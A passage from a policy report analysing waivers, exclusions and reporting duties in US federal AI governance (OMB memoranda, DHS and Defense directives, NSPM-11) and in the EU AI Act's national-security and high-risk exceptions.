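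The inventory form has a similar gap. Agencies must answer questions about testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals only for systems that are fully deployed and that the agency itself considers high-impact. An agency therefore doesn't have to answer them for a system that it reclassifies or keeps in a pilot, but it must still answer them for a system under a waiver. The Department of Energy, for example, answered the question about independent review by stating that its CAIO "has waived this minimum practice and reported such waiver to OMB", according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology. A reader of that inventory can see which safeguard is missing, but may find no answers for a reclassified system.

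Agencies must still list pilots in the inventory and give a start date, so an outsider can work out how long a supposedly limited trial has been running.

### How agencies wrote the power into their own plans

M-25-21 required each agency that uses AI to publish a compliance plan. OMB (2025) issued a template for the plans on 16 September, two weeks before they were due. The template has two questions about waivers. Agencies with their own criteria for granting waivers must describe them, and every agency must explain how it will issue, deny, revoke, certify and track waivers. An agency could use its answers to set a stricter test than OMB's, but it doesn't have to.

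The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) uses the sternest language. Shakir (2025), in *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, writes that the memorandum allows waivers "in exceptional circumstances" and promises to approach them with the utmost scrutiny. The quoted phrase does not appear in M-25-21. NARA's test, as written, is also looser than OMB's. Its CAIO may waive a practice that would "impede critical operations", whereas OMB requires an *unacceptable* impediment, and almost any safeguard impedes operations a little. This was probably a paraphrasing error, and OMB's wording would still govern, but a NARA official who consults only the plan would find the looser test. The issue is hypothetical for now because NARA reported no high-impact AI.

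The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs human resources policy for the federal government, moved waiver decisions from its chief AI officer (CAIO) to its AI Governance Board. Under its *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Ashmore, 2025), an office that cannot meet a required practice applies to the board for a waiver. OPM's director chairs the board, the CAIO is vice-chair, and the general counsel and the senior privacy official are members. An application needs a justification, a risk assessment with proposed mitigations and, "if applicable", a timeline for full compliance. The board can refuse the application, approve it or attach conditions.

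This has clear advantages. The office that wants the waiver is now separate from those who grant it, and a privacy official takes part. M-25-21 gives the power to the CAIO, who may not delegate it "down", but a board under the agency's director is hardly a step down, so the arrangement may be consistent with OMB's text. The timeline also makes some waivers resemble the extensions that M-25-21 left out. But Ashmore describes the ground for a waiver only as an office's inability to meet a practice, which could cover a shortage of staff or money. The plan's account of the process also omits the yearly certification, the 30-day report and OMB's two grounds for a waiver, all of which still apply to OPM.

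Kuppa (2025), in *Department of Labor Compliance Plan*, adopts OMB's waiver criteria and expects no waivers. If one became necessary, the CAIO's office would document the decision and direct the agency concerned. The plan refers to waiving "OMB recommended practices", although these practices are compulsory for high-impact AI.

Labor put more effort into deciding which systems are high-impact. The CAIO's office analyses each system with the people who run it, then takes its findings to a group that includes the civil rights, privacy and legal offices. If the CAIO's office and the agency cannot agree, the department does not authorise the system. The department records the outcome on an impact assessment form, which FedScoop's comparison of the plans noted was absent from Labor's plan the year before. Kuppa also promises an outside audit of compliance whenever the CAIO's office has helped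 build a system. This goes beyond what M-25-21 requires and addresses the problem of an office checking its own work. An agency that wants to limit waivers and exemptions can evidently do so under the current rules.

The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC, told OMB that none of its systems needed a waiver and that it would formalise a process once it had approved an AI policy. Yet two answers later it said it had already outlined a "straightforward process", in which the CAIO sets the criteria and grants a waiver only when this is "necessary and justified". The agency's CAIO is also its chief information officer, which OMB allows. The plan cites M-25-21 for a paragraph on systems exempt from the inventory, but that paragraph appears only in M-24-10. The agency is small and had two weeks to fill in the template,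 so it may just have updated its old answers. But its work falls within the categories OMB presumes to be high-impact, which include decisions on parole and supervised release, so a careful waiver procedure would matter more there than at the National Archives.

### Homeland Security's power to waive its own prohibitions

All of these plans deal with waivers from OMB's minimum practices. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has given its CAIO a broader power to waive rules that the department wrote for itself. Its Directive 139-08 dates from January 2025. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* reported that month that the directive prohibited some uses of AI. According to CDO Magazine, these included improper profiling of people, unlawful or improper large-scale surveillance, and sharing data with third parties for forbidden purposes.

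The revised directive, *Artificial Intelligence Use and Acquisition*, took effect in September 2026. Wilkinson found it mostly in line with the original. It still bars improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals", along with improper predictions of people's emotional state or future behaviour. The CAIO can now waive even these prohibitions, but a waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy".

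A waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy. A CAIO therefore cannot use the provision to permit unlawful surveillance, or to avoid OMB's test for high-impact AI, which is part of the government-wide policy in M-25-21. A surveillance system that needed a waiver from the DHS ban would still need testing and an impact assessment, unless the CAIO also waived those requirements on OMB's grounds and reported the waiver.

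That leaves the uses that only DHS forbids. Some surveillance is lawful but what the directive calls "improper", and the department's own ban may be the only rule against it. M-25-21 does not list prohibited uses, so it does not require a CAIO who lifts such a ban to tell OMB. The gap could be even wider for intelligence work. The original directive covered the department's intelligence units, according to CDO Magazine, but OMB's minimum practices do not. If the revised directive kept that coverage, a waiver could remove the only AI-specific safeguards for those units.

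Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center thinks the limit will do little in practice. She told Wilkinson that it was "still a loophole big enough to drive a truck through", since any capable CAIO could write a justification explaining away a conflict with other policies. Tom Bowman objects to the lack of review, notice and an expiry date. His procedural objection is easier to fix, because DHS could copy the 30-day report, yearly certification and public summary from M-25-21.

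If DHS doesn't have to publish a waiver, it can do what its directive forbids while the ban stays in the text. A repeal would change the text, and a reporter could find it by comparing the two versions, as Wilkinson did with other changes. In the department's defense, it went beyond OMB when it banned these uses, and it could have repealed the bans altogether. Agencies might also be more willing to adopt strict prohibitions if they can lift them in an emergency, which is Barron and Rakoff's argument for big waivers.

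The CAIO may seldom need the power because the ban covers only "improper" monitoring. An official who considers a programme proper can conclude that the ban does not apply, much as an agency can reclassify a system under M-25-21. The chief privacy officer might have been expected to disagree, but the revision changed that officer's duty from ensuring that AI does not erode privacy protections to ensuring only that it complies with them.

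Critics already have in mind a $125 million contract that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, awarded to Thomson Reuters Special Services in September 2026. The services would make it possible to monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal or fraudulent behaviour before it happens. This seems close to what the directive prohibits, although Wilkinson does not report that the CAIO has granted a waiver for it. An ICE spokesperson replied that the agency's use of AI is subject to governance, documentation and reporting requirements, and that ICE would check any AI in the contract for consistency with the directive. Since the directive now includes the waiver clause, a system operating under a waiver could pass that check. The article includes no DHS response to the objections to the clause itself.

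## Exclusions and waivers for US national-security systems

An agency needs a waiver only for a system that OMB's rules cover. M-25-21 excludes any AI "being used as a component of a National Security System", so an agency can run such a system without meeting OMB's testing requirement or telling OMB. The memo also exempts the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices, although a footnote encourages them to follow those practices.

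The exclusion for national security systems depends on what the system does, so the Department of Defense has no blanket exemption. Its compliance statement (Department of Defense, 2024) describes efforts to bring medical devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration into line with M-24-10. The intelligence exclusion depends instead on who runs the system, so an intelligence agency that ranks job applicants with software too routine to count as a national security system still doesn't have to follow the minimum practices.

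### What counts as a national security system

The federal information security law defines a national security system in 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6). The definition covers information systems that an agency or its contractor runs and that involve intelligence activities, cryptology for national security, command of military forces, or equipment built into a weapon. It also covers systems critical to a military or intelligence mission, except routine business applications such as payroll and logistics, and systems that the agency must protect at all times under the procedures for classified information.

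The agency that runs a system first decides whether the system meets this definition. It has some discretion, because the statute does not say how large a system's intelligence role must be, and the exception for routine business applies only to the mission-critical category. Suppose the border agency in the earlier example sends every face match to an intelligence service. Its cameras mainly help officers decide whom to question, but the agency could argue that they also involve intelligence activities.

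The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) responds to public comments on the draft that the office (OMB) published in 2023. Some critics feared that agencies could exempt systems with a trivial, or "de minimis", national security purpose, which could shield tools used in policing and immigration. Others asked OMB to state that its rules cover dual-use systems, meaning those that also serve purposes other than national security or that civilian and intelligence agencies share.

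OMB made no changes, replying that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required it to exclude national security systems and that a separate memorandum would set rules for them. It also argued that an agency would not lightly designate a system as a national security system, because the statute limits the grounds for doing so and the designation brings strict cybersecurity controls.

Those controls make it harder to relabel an ordinary system, but an agency whose system is already on a classified network has done most of that work. They also address a different risk. Good network security can stop an intruder from altering a watchlist, but it doesn't show how often the camera matches the wrong face. OMB's better answer was the promise of separate rules for national-security systems. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but Vought kept the exclusion.

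### The 2024 framework and its repeal

In October 2024, the White House issued separate rules for national-security systems under National Security Memorandum 25, in its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Every federal use of AI was meant to fall under either OMB's guidance or the framework.

The framework also largely addressed the critics' concern about policing and immigration. It applied M-24-10's list of presumed cases to national security systems whenever the activity took place in the United States, affected US persons or related to immigration. The border agency would therefore have gained little by moving its cameras into an intelligence system, because they would still have been presumed high-impact and the agency would have had to assess and test them.

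The framework banned some uses of AI. Agencies could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, or remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight. Chief AI officers could waive the minimum practices but not these bans, while the revised Homeland Security directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive prohibitions too. Some of the bans were narrow. One forbade tracking people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights, so an agency with any additional reason could argue that the ban did not apply.

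The waiver clause was stricter than OMB's in several ways. A CAIO had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials, and a waiver lasted at most a year, though the CAIO could renew it. The CAIO had to inform the agency's leadership immediately, and the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. Civil liberties and privacy officers had to include every waiver in the annual reports they send to Congress under a 2007 statute. But the CAIO could still grant a waiver by citing an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", the same loose ground as in OMB's guidance. The public would see only a yearly count of the waivers granted and still active, without the summaries that OMB requires for civilian systems.

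President Trump ended this arrangement on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The framework was guidance issued under that memorandum, so it is no longer in force. Agencies had 180 days to start following its minimum practices, so the practices applied for only about thirteen months.

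NSPM-11 still forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum gives agencies little information about how to do this. EPIC has a point, since a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, while the framework had ruled out some uses that might otherwise have been legal.

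More detailed rules may replace the framework. NSPM-11 gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, until 3 September 2026 to issue a policy for AI in national-security systems. The policy should be as consistent with M-25-21 as is "appropriate", so it could include a similar waiver clause. The president also ordered a classified annex by the same date, so some of the rules may be secret.

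NSPM-11 contains one tightly limited waiver, which applies to suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including one that no company may be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. An agency head may allow exceptions of up to a year and must personally report each one in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The memorandum sets no comparable terms for an agency that wants to skip a safety test and leaves those terms to the policies still to be written.

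### Urgent military need and autonomous weapons

The Defense Department has had a separate rule for autonomous weapons since 2012. Its latest revision dates from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That version, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

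Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it, unless an exemption applies. They check that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and that the weapon will break off or ask for instructions if it cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area. Before fielding, they also check that testing has assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions.

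Any of the officials involved in these reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". This process is more strongly checked than a CAIO's waiver of OMB's practices, because one official asks and a more senior one decides. But the directive does not define urgent military need, and its waiver clause does not require a risk assessment or an expiry date. The waiver covers only the senior review. Separate sections still require testing and a legal review, so a weapon with a waiver should be tested, but the three officials need not examine the results before troops receive it.

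A programme needs neither the review nor a waiver if its weapon falls into one of four exempt categories. The broadest is semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks are also exempt.

A drone that identifies vehicles and waits for an operator to choose one is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If a software update adds a mode in which the drone selects vehicles without an operator, it needs the review even if that mode is seldom used. The exemption therefore depends on how the designers intend the weapon to function, which the programme office knows best and may prefer to describe narrowly. The department's purchasing guidance must require programmes to document that they qualify, and a working group can advise, only if asked, on doubtful cases.

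According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, an enacted law requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver is expected to last. This partly fills the gap in the directive, although the law as AGORA summarises it sets no maximum duration. The law also covers only waivers, so the committees don't receive these notices about weapons that a programme has placed in an exempt category.

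The directive may soon change. NSPM-11 ordered an update by 3 September 2026 and annual reviews after that, but no new version appears to have been published by early December. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Secretary in a letter what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force. If the department narrowed the directive's review requirement, it would need fewer waivers and Congress would get fewer notices. Congress could prevent that by putting the requirement into statute. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

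### The Barrier Removal Board

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, created a much broader waiver power in January 2026. In an AI strategy memorandum signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Department of War (2026) told its under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth described the same power in a speech and called the body a "barrier removal SWAT team".

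Hegseth's memorandum lists the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, including obstacles to data sharing, slow hiring, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks, and test and evaluation. Some of these requirements probably should go. For example, if one military service has already approved a program's security, a second full review by another service may add months of delay but little safety. But the board's authority also covers tests that matter more for safety, such as one that shows whether a targeting aid confuses ambulances with trucks.

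The memorandum gives no test for when the board should grant a waiver, and it does not require a risk assessment, a time limit, or a report to Congress or the public. Its general guidance favours waivers, since it tells staff to treat moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". In the earlier model's terms, Hegseth has told the board in advance that the loss from delay, c, usually exceeds the expected harm, H.

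The officials involved also have conflicting duties. Under Directive 3000.09, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing of autonomous weapons and helps decide whether they may enter development. The same official now establishes the board that can remove testing requirements. The Deputy Secretary, who decides on waivers of the senior review, receives monthly reports on how quickly the department's main AI projects deploy their systems. The strategy measures both officials' success by speed, though they may still weigh the risks conscientiously.

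It is unclear whether the board could waive the senior review of autonomous weapons. The review is a department policy, not a statute, so the wording of the board's authority covers it. But the directive reserves the decision to waive the review for the Deputy Secretary, and the board can refer difficult cases to that office. This matters for oversight because the law on notifying Congress covers waivers issued under the directive. If the board used its own authority, the department could argue that it had no waiver to report.

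The board should have less power over the department's ordinary systems, such as software in military hospitals. The department cannot cancel a government-wide rule with its own memorandum, and under M-25-21 only the chief AI officer (CAIO) can waive the minimum practices.

### Who learns of these exits

The following table compares the reporting duties in each text.

| Exit | Who decides | Who must be told | What must be published |
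|---|---|---|---|
| National security system exclusion, M-25-21 | The agency, applying the statute | Nobody, under the memorandum | Nothing |
| Waiver under the 2024 framework, now rescinded | CAIO | Department head and national security adviser within three days; Congress in annual reports | Yearly totals |
| Supplier exception, NSPM-11 | Agency head | Two presidential advisers within 30 days | Nothing |
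| Waiver of senior review, Directive 3000.09 | Deputy Secretary | Congressional defense committees within 30 days | Nothing |
| Barrier Removal Board waiver | The board | No duty stated | Nothing |

There is little public evidence of how often the department uses these waivers and exemptions. After the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, the news site Breaking Defense cited a statement that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review. It pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver. The first explanation could mean that the department was cautious about autonomy, or that programmes designed or described their weapons to stay in the exempt categories. The second would mean that waivers had replaced the review in practice. Breaking Defense added that more recent Pentagon statements had been more ambiguous.

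Little seems to have changed since then. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies its autonomous weapons directive and which weapons have gone through the process.

The department has good reasons to keep some of this secret. An adversary could learn from a published waiver which weapon the military had rushed into service and which conditions it had not been tested in. Reporting to Congress in confidence avoids that risk and still provides some oversight. Committee members can question the officials responsible and restrict a programme's funding, so they can supply both a chance of detection, q, and a penalty, F, in the earlier model.

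But the committees may not hear of a waiver until up to a month after the decision, when the weapon may already be in use, and they rely heavily on the department's own account of the risks. Outside engineers cannot point out flaws in the justification because they are not allowed to read it. Someone whom a classified system wrongly flags as a threat is unlikely to learn that the agency skipped a test, and cannot complain about it without knowing.

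Some information could be made public with little risk to security. The 2024 framework's yearly totals would have shown whether waivers were becoming routine, though not whether they were justified. To assess justification, an inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could read a sample of the classified files and publish how many contained an adequate risk assessment. The sample would have to include files on weapons that programmes had declared exempt, since those weapons never needed a waiver.

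## Exclusions in the EU AI Act and who can review them

The national-security exclusion in the EU's AI Act works much like the American one, since a government body can rely on it without filing anything. It is wider in one respect, because it also covers private companies doing security work. But the EU's highest court has repeatedly refused to let governments escape EU law just by invoking national security, and it may one day have to decide how far this exclusion reaches.

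### What Article 2(3) leaves out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), excludes AI systems to the extent that they are marketed, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities".

The words "where and in so far" tie the exclusion to a particular use of the system. If the border agency in the earlier example runs its cameras for an intelligence service in the morning and for the traffic police in the afternoon, only the morning use can fall outside the Act. "Exclusively" narrows the exclusion. A search that checks each face against both a list of terrorism suspects and a list of people with unpaid fines has two purposes, so the Act still applies. The phrase about the type of entity widens the exclusion, so it also covers a contractor that runs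 the cameras for the intelligence service.

Article 2(3) also excludes systems that nobody has put on the EU market, if their output is used in the EU exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A security service could therefore buy face matches from a foreign company that has never had to follow the Act.

Many systems have both civilian and security uses. Recital 24 in the version published by the Council of the EU (2024) covers these systems. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. They are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The table applies Recital 24 to the cameras.

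| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company builds the cameras for an intelligence service, which uses them only against terrorism | No |
| The service lends them to the police for a week to look for burglars | Yes, and the police must make sure that the cameras comply |
| The company sells the same model to police forces and intelligence services | Yes for the company, but not for the intelligence service's own use |
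| An intelligence service buys an ordinary police model and uses it only against terrorism | Not for that use |

In the last two cases, the company has to build and test the product to the Act's standards, so the intelligence service gets some of the benefit. But the service is free of the duties the Act puts on users of high-risk systems, such as assigning trained people to oversee the system and keeping its logs.

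*The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, argues that the market may limit the exclusion. Security agencies often lack the money and staff to build their own AI, and a supplier that wants to avoid the Act altogether would have to make a separate version just for them, which Vogiatzoglou doubts would be profitable. This is plausible for face-matching tools, which police forces everywhere buy, but less reassuring for tools with no civilian market, such as software that ranks intercepted messages, because the supplier has no other customers to lose.

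The Act does not define national security. An agency therefore makes the first judgment about whether its own system is excluded, and it does not have to register the system, notify anyone or write down its reasons.

### How the exclusion got into the Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 excluded only systems for military purposes. Member state governments then rewrote the clause in the Council. Slovenia, which chaired the Council at the time, wrote an early version. ECNL (2022), a legal centre for civil-society groups, complained that this version did not make clear whether the Act would cover a system that a company developed on its own initiative and marketed only to armed forces. Under the final wording, the Act does not cover such a system.

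The journalists' group Investigate Europe obtained more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' closed meetings. Minutes from 18 November 2022 record France's representative insisting that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", according to *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025). Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later backed the French position. The Council's negotiating position exempted military, defence and national-security systems. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* describes this exemption as the will of a number of member states.

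The European Parliament resisted the exclusion until the final negotiations in December 2023. A source in the Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle was "one of the toughest and we lost it". A lawyer for the Parliament's conservative group objected most to the exclusion covering outside suppliers, saying that France could ask the Chinese government for satellite pictures and use them without following the Act.

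The governments' legal argument rests on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Recital 24 repeats the argument and adds that security work has special operational needs. On this view, the exclusion gives governments nothing new, because the Treaty already placed national security outside the EU's powers.

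In 2021, a year after two defeats in court, the Council put an earlier, almost identical version of the AI Act's clause into a proposed regulation on the privacy of electronic communications. That regulation never became law. Vogiatzoglou treats both clauses as a response to the court's rulings.

### The Court's rulings on national security

The EU's Court of Justice decided *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net* on 6 October 2020. The first concerned a British law that let ministers order phone and internet companies to give the intelligence agencies bulk data about their customers' communications. The second concerned French and Belgian rules that made such companies store the data. Several governments argued that EU law did not apply, because the measures protected national security and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union left that to them.

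The Court disagreed, holding that a national-security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable when the state imposes duties on private companies whose handling of data EU law already regulates. The EU's rules for telecoms companies apply when an intelligence service orders a phone company to collect and supply messages, but not when the service intercepts them with its own equipment.

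The Court also defined national security as the protection of the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. This includes protection against activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitution, politics, economy or society. Public security is broader and includes ordinary serious crime. According to the Court, a threat to national security differs from the "general and permanent risk" of tensions or serious offences in its nature, its seriousness and the specific circumstances behind it.

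At the border crossing, a warning that members of a particular armed group plan to enter the country next week would probably qualify, but a standing search for anyone wanted for robbery would not, even though robbery is a serious crime.

The distinction is hard to apply to AI. Vogiatzoglou notes that EU law defines public security in very similar terms, so the difference depends largely on whether a threat is severe and either present or foreseeable. A company that designs a camera cannot know which kind of threat a customer will face three years later, and the customer's reason for using it may change without anyone noticing. Suppose the border agency switches on its cameras after the warning about the armed group, and the group never comes. If the cameras are still running a year later, they are probably serving public security, but no official has had to make a new decision.

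In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court allowed a government to order companies to keep everyone's data only while the government faced a serious threat that was genuine and present or foreseeable. The order had to be limited in time, and a court or an independent body with binding powers had to be able to review it. Article 2(3) of the AI Act requires neither a time limit nor such a review.

Later rulings have mostly confirmed this approach. In 2022, in a case about the Irish police, the Court ruled that even particularly serious crime is not equivalent to a threat to national security. In January 2024 it ruled that an Austrian parliamentary committee's investigation of a police agency for state protection was not a national-security activity merely because of its subject. Data protection law therefore applied to the committee, even though no private company was involved. The Court has also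 been strict about other exemptions that governments grant themselves, including emergency approvals for banned pesticides. No case about Article 2(3) had reached the Court when Vogiatzoglou wrote in December 2024, and it appears not to have ruled on the clause since.

### Does the exclusion conflict with these rulings?

Vogiatzoglou thinks the exclusion in Article 2(3) arguably conflicts with the Court's case law. The Court distinguished between states acting alone and states acting through private companies, while Article 2(3) treats the two alike. She considers the Court's case law part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above a regulation such as the AI Act, so she thinks the Court could make the exclusion conform to it. She told Maggiore and colleagues that the Court requires a member state "to really justify" an appeal to national security.

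A good reply is that the Court was interpreting a directive that already governed telecoms companies, and asked whether governments could escape a law that otherwise applied to them. It did not hold that every EU law must cover national security. The EU's legislators could have passed no AI Act, or one that covered only toys, so presumably they could also pass one that excludes intelligence work by private contractors.

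The reply seems stronger on the narrow point, but the 2020 rulings still seriously weaken the governments' claim that the Treaty required the exclusion. The reply also does not settle what "national security" means in Article 2(3). The Court could keep the clause and apply its own definition, which would bring most policing and border control back under the Act. A judge who wanted to avoid a clash with the legislature would probably do this.

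Other laws also limit the exclusion. Because of the 2020 rulings, the similar exclusion in EU data protection law covers only purely governmental activity. Vogiatzoglou argues that data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply if the border agency's face-matching software uses photographs that a phone company or police force first collected. The European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security, also applies. A traveller may therefore be able to complain to a data protection authority or sue. Neither route fully replaces the AI Act, because data protection law has much less detail on how to test a system's accuracy before deployment.

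Lawyers and scholars disagree about how much this protects people. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemptions will have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel replied that such oversight usually begins only after a violation, and that the people affected are often too vulnerable to complain or don't trust the authorities to listen. Van Brakel's point applies especially to secret systems, because a traveller pulled aside at the border will rarely know that software picked them out, let alone which legal exclusion the agency relied on.

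### Live face recognition by the police

The Act's other exceptions are narrower, and it names a reviewer for most of them. Article 5 bans the police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must also pass a law permitting such use. The list covers 16 kinds of crime, and Maggiore and colleagues report that France, Italy, Hungary and four other countries pushed to widen it.

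Police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, except under the 24-hour allowance for urgent cases described earlier. Suppose police switch on cameras in a railway station at 10:00 on Monday to find a kidnapped child. They have until 10:00 on Tuesday to request approval. If the judge refuses on Wednesday, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. But Article 5 sets no deadline for the judge's decision, and deleting the data does not compensate anyone the police have already detained by mistake.

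Even so, this is the best-supervised exception in the Act. The police must notify two national authorities of each use. The Commission receives yearly reports that include how judges decided, and it must publish combined figures. If a police force often claimed urgency and judges often ruled against it, those reports would reflect that.

The police do not need this approval in prisons or border control areas, because Recital 19 does not count them as publicly accessible places. Maggiore and colleagues report that Greece's ambassador demanded an explicit exclusion for both in November 2023. The Act therefore gives a passenger at a railway station more protection than a traveller at a border crossing, where the same live search is high-risk but not banned.

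### A provider's own finding that a system is not high-risk

Besides the "narrow procedural task" ground, Article 6(3) lets providers exempt a listed system if it only improves work a person has already finished, only detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or only prepares for an assessment. The last ground could be broad. If software sorts visa applications into two piles for officials, a company could call it preparatory, even though an official may spend two minutes on one pile and an hour on the other. That argument would fail if the software profiled applicants.

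In an internal paper that Maggiore and colleagues obtained, the Parliament's legal service warned of "a high level of subjectivity left to companies", which seemed to conflict with the Act's purpose.

A national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products already on sale, can examine the system, overrule the provider and order it to comply. If the provider misclassified the system to avoid the requirements, the authority must also fine it. Unlike the OMB memorandum's reclassification rules, the Act therefore provides both a chance of detection, q, and a penalty, F.

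Whether the fines are large enough to deter deliberate misclassification depends on the company. Suppose that following the rules would cost a provider €400,000 and that it bears none of the harm itself. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If it expected a fine of €15 million, a chance of detection above 2.7% would be enough to deter it, since 0.4 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.027. For a small company, the maximum is whichever amount is *lower*. With a turnover of €5 million, it would risk at most €150,000, which is less than it saves, even if it were certain to be caught. The order to comply still matters, because it means that a small company can only delay compliance. A company that misclassifies its system by honest mistake faces the order but not the fine. Such mistakes are a common risk if surveys are right that many firms are unsure how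 to classify their systems.

Detection depends on authorities knowing that these systems exist. The 2024 Act made providers register them in an EU database, with the ground for the finding and a short summary of the reasons. In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting this duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, its package for simplifying the Act. Without registration, authorities would have had to find exempted systems in other ways, such as through complaints from people who had been harmed.

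The Council and the Parliament kept registration but shortened the form. In the recitals to the final amendment, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Keeping registration matters because the database will be one of the few places where the public can count how often organisations exempt themselves from an AI rule.

The same amendment makes another kind of reclassification easier. AI can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device. The new definition of a safety component depends partly on the purpose the provider gives it, and the recitals exclude AI meant solely for convenience, efficiency or performance. A manufacturer might therefore describe a program that adjusts a lift's braking as making the ride smoother. That description should not exempt the program if a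 fault could injure passengers, because the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers health and safety.

### Emergency approval, secret registration and extra time

Before anyone can sell or use a high-risk system, it normally has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority postpone this check for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life. The authority can do so only for a limited period, and only if it concludes that the system meets the substantive requirements. It must inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object, and the Commission rules on any objection.

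The Article 46 exemption is far stricter than an American waiver under M-25-21, because the applicant needs outside approval and postpones only the formal check. In an emergency, the police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without prior approval. During a flood, for example, a rescue service could use an unassessed system that predicts which buildings will collapse. It must then request approval "without undue delay", but Article 46 has no 24-hour limit like the one for face recognition. The notice to other countries leaves out sensitive operational data about police work, so they may have little basis for an objection.

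For many systems, the conformity assessment that Article 46 postpones is not very independent, because providers of most systems on the high-risk list carry it out themselves. Biometric systems are the main exception, but providers can assess even some of those internally.

Under Article 49(4), the police and the migration, asylum and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a secure part of the EU database. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can see it, usually data protection authorities or bodies that meet similar standards of independence. There is a reasonable case for keeping the entries from the public, because a smuggler could learn from them which crossing uses which software. The security case for shortening the entries is weaker, since only regulators can read them. In the 2024 Act, the secret entry for such a system omitted the description of its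 data and operating logic. If the provider had found under Article 6(3) that a police or border system was not high-risk, the entry also omitted the ground for that finding and the summary of reasons. A regulator looking for doubtful findings would have had to request the file for each system.

Article 111 gives AI in the EU's large border and police databases extra time to comply. These databases include the Schengen Information System, which border guards use to check for wanted people, and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. Under the 2024 text, AI components in use before 2 August 2027 do not have to comply until the end of 2030. The EU's legislators granted this extension, but for those years the effect on an asylum seeker is much the same as if the agencies that run the databases had exempted themselves. The agencies do not need to request a waiver.

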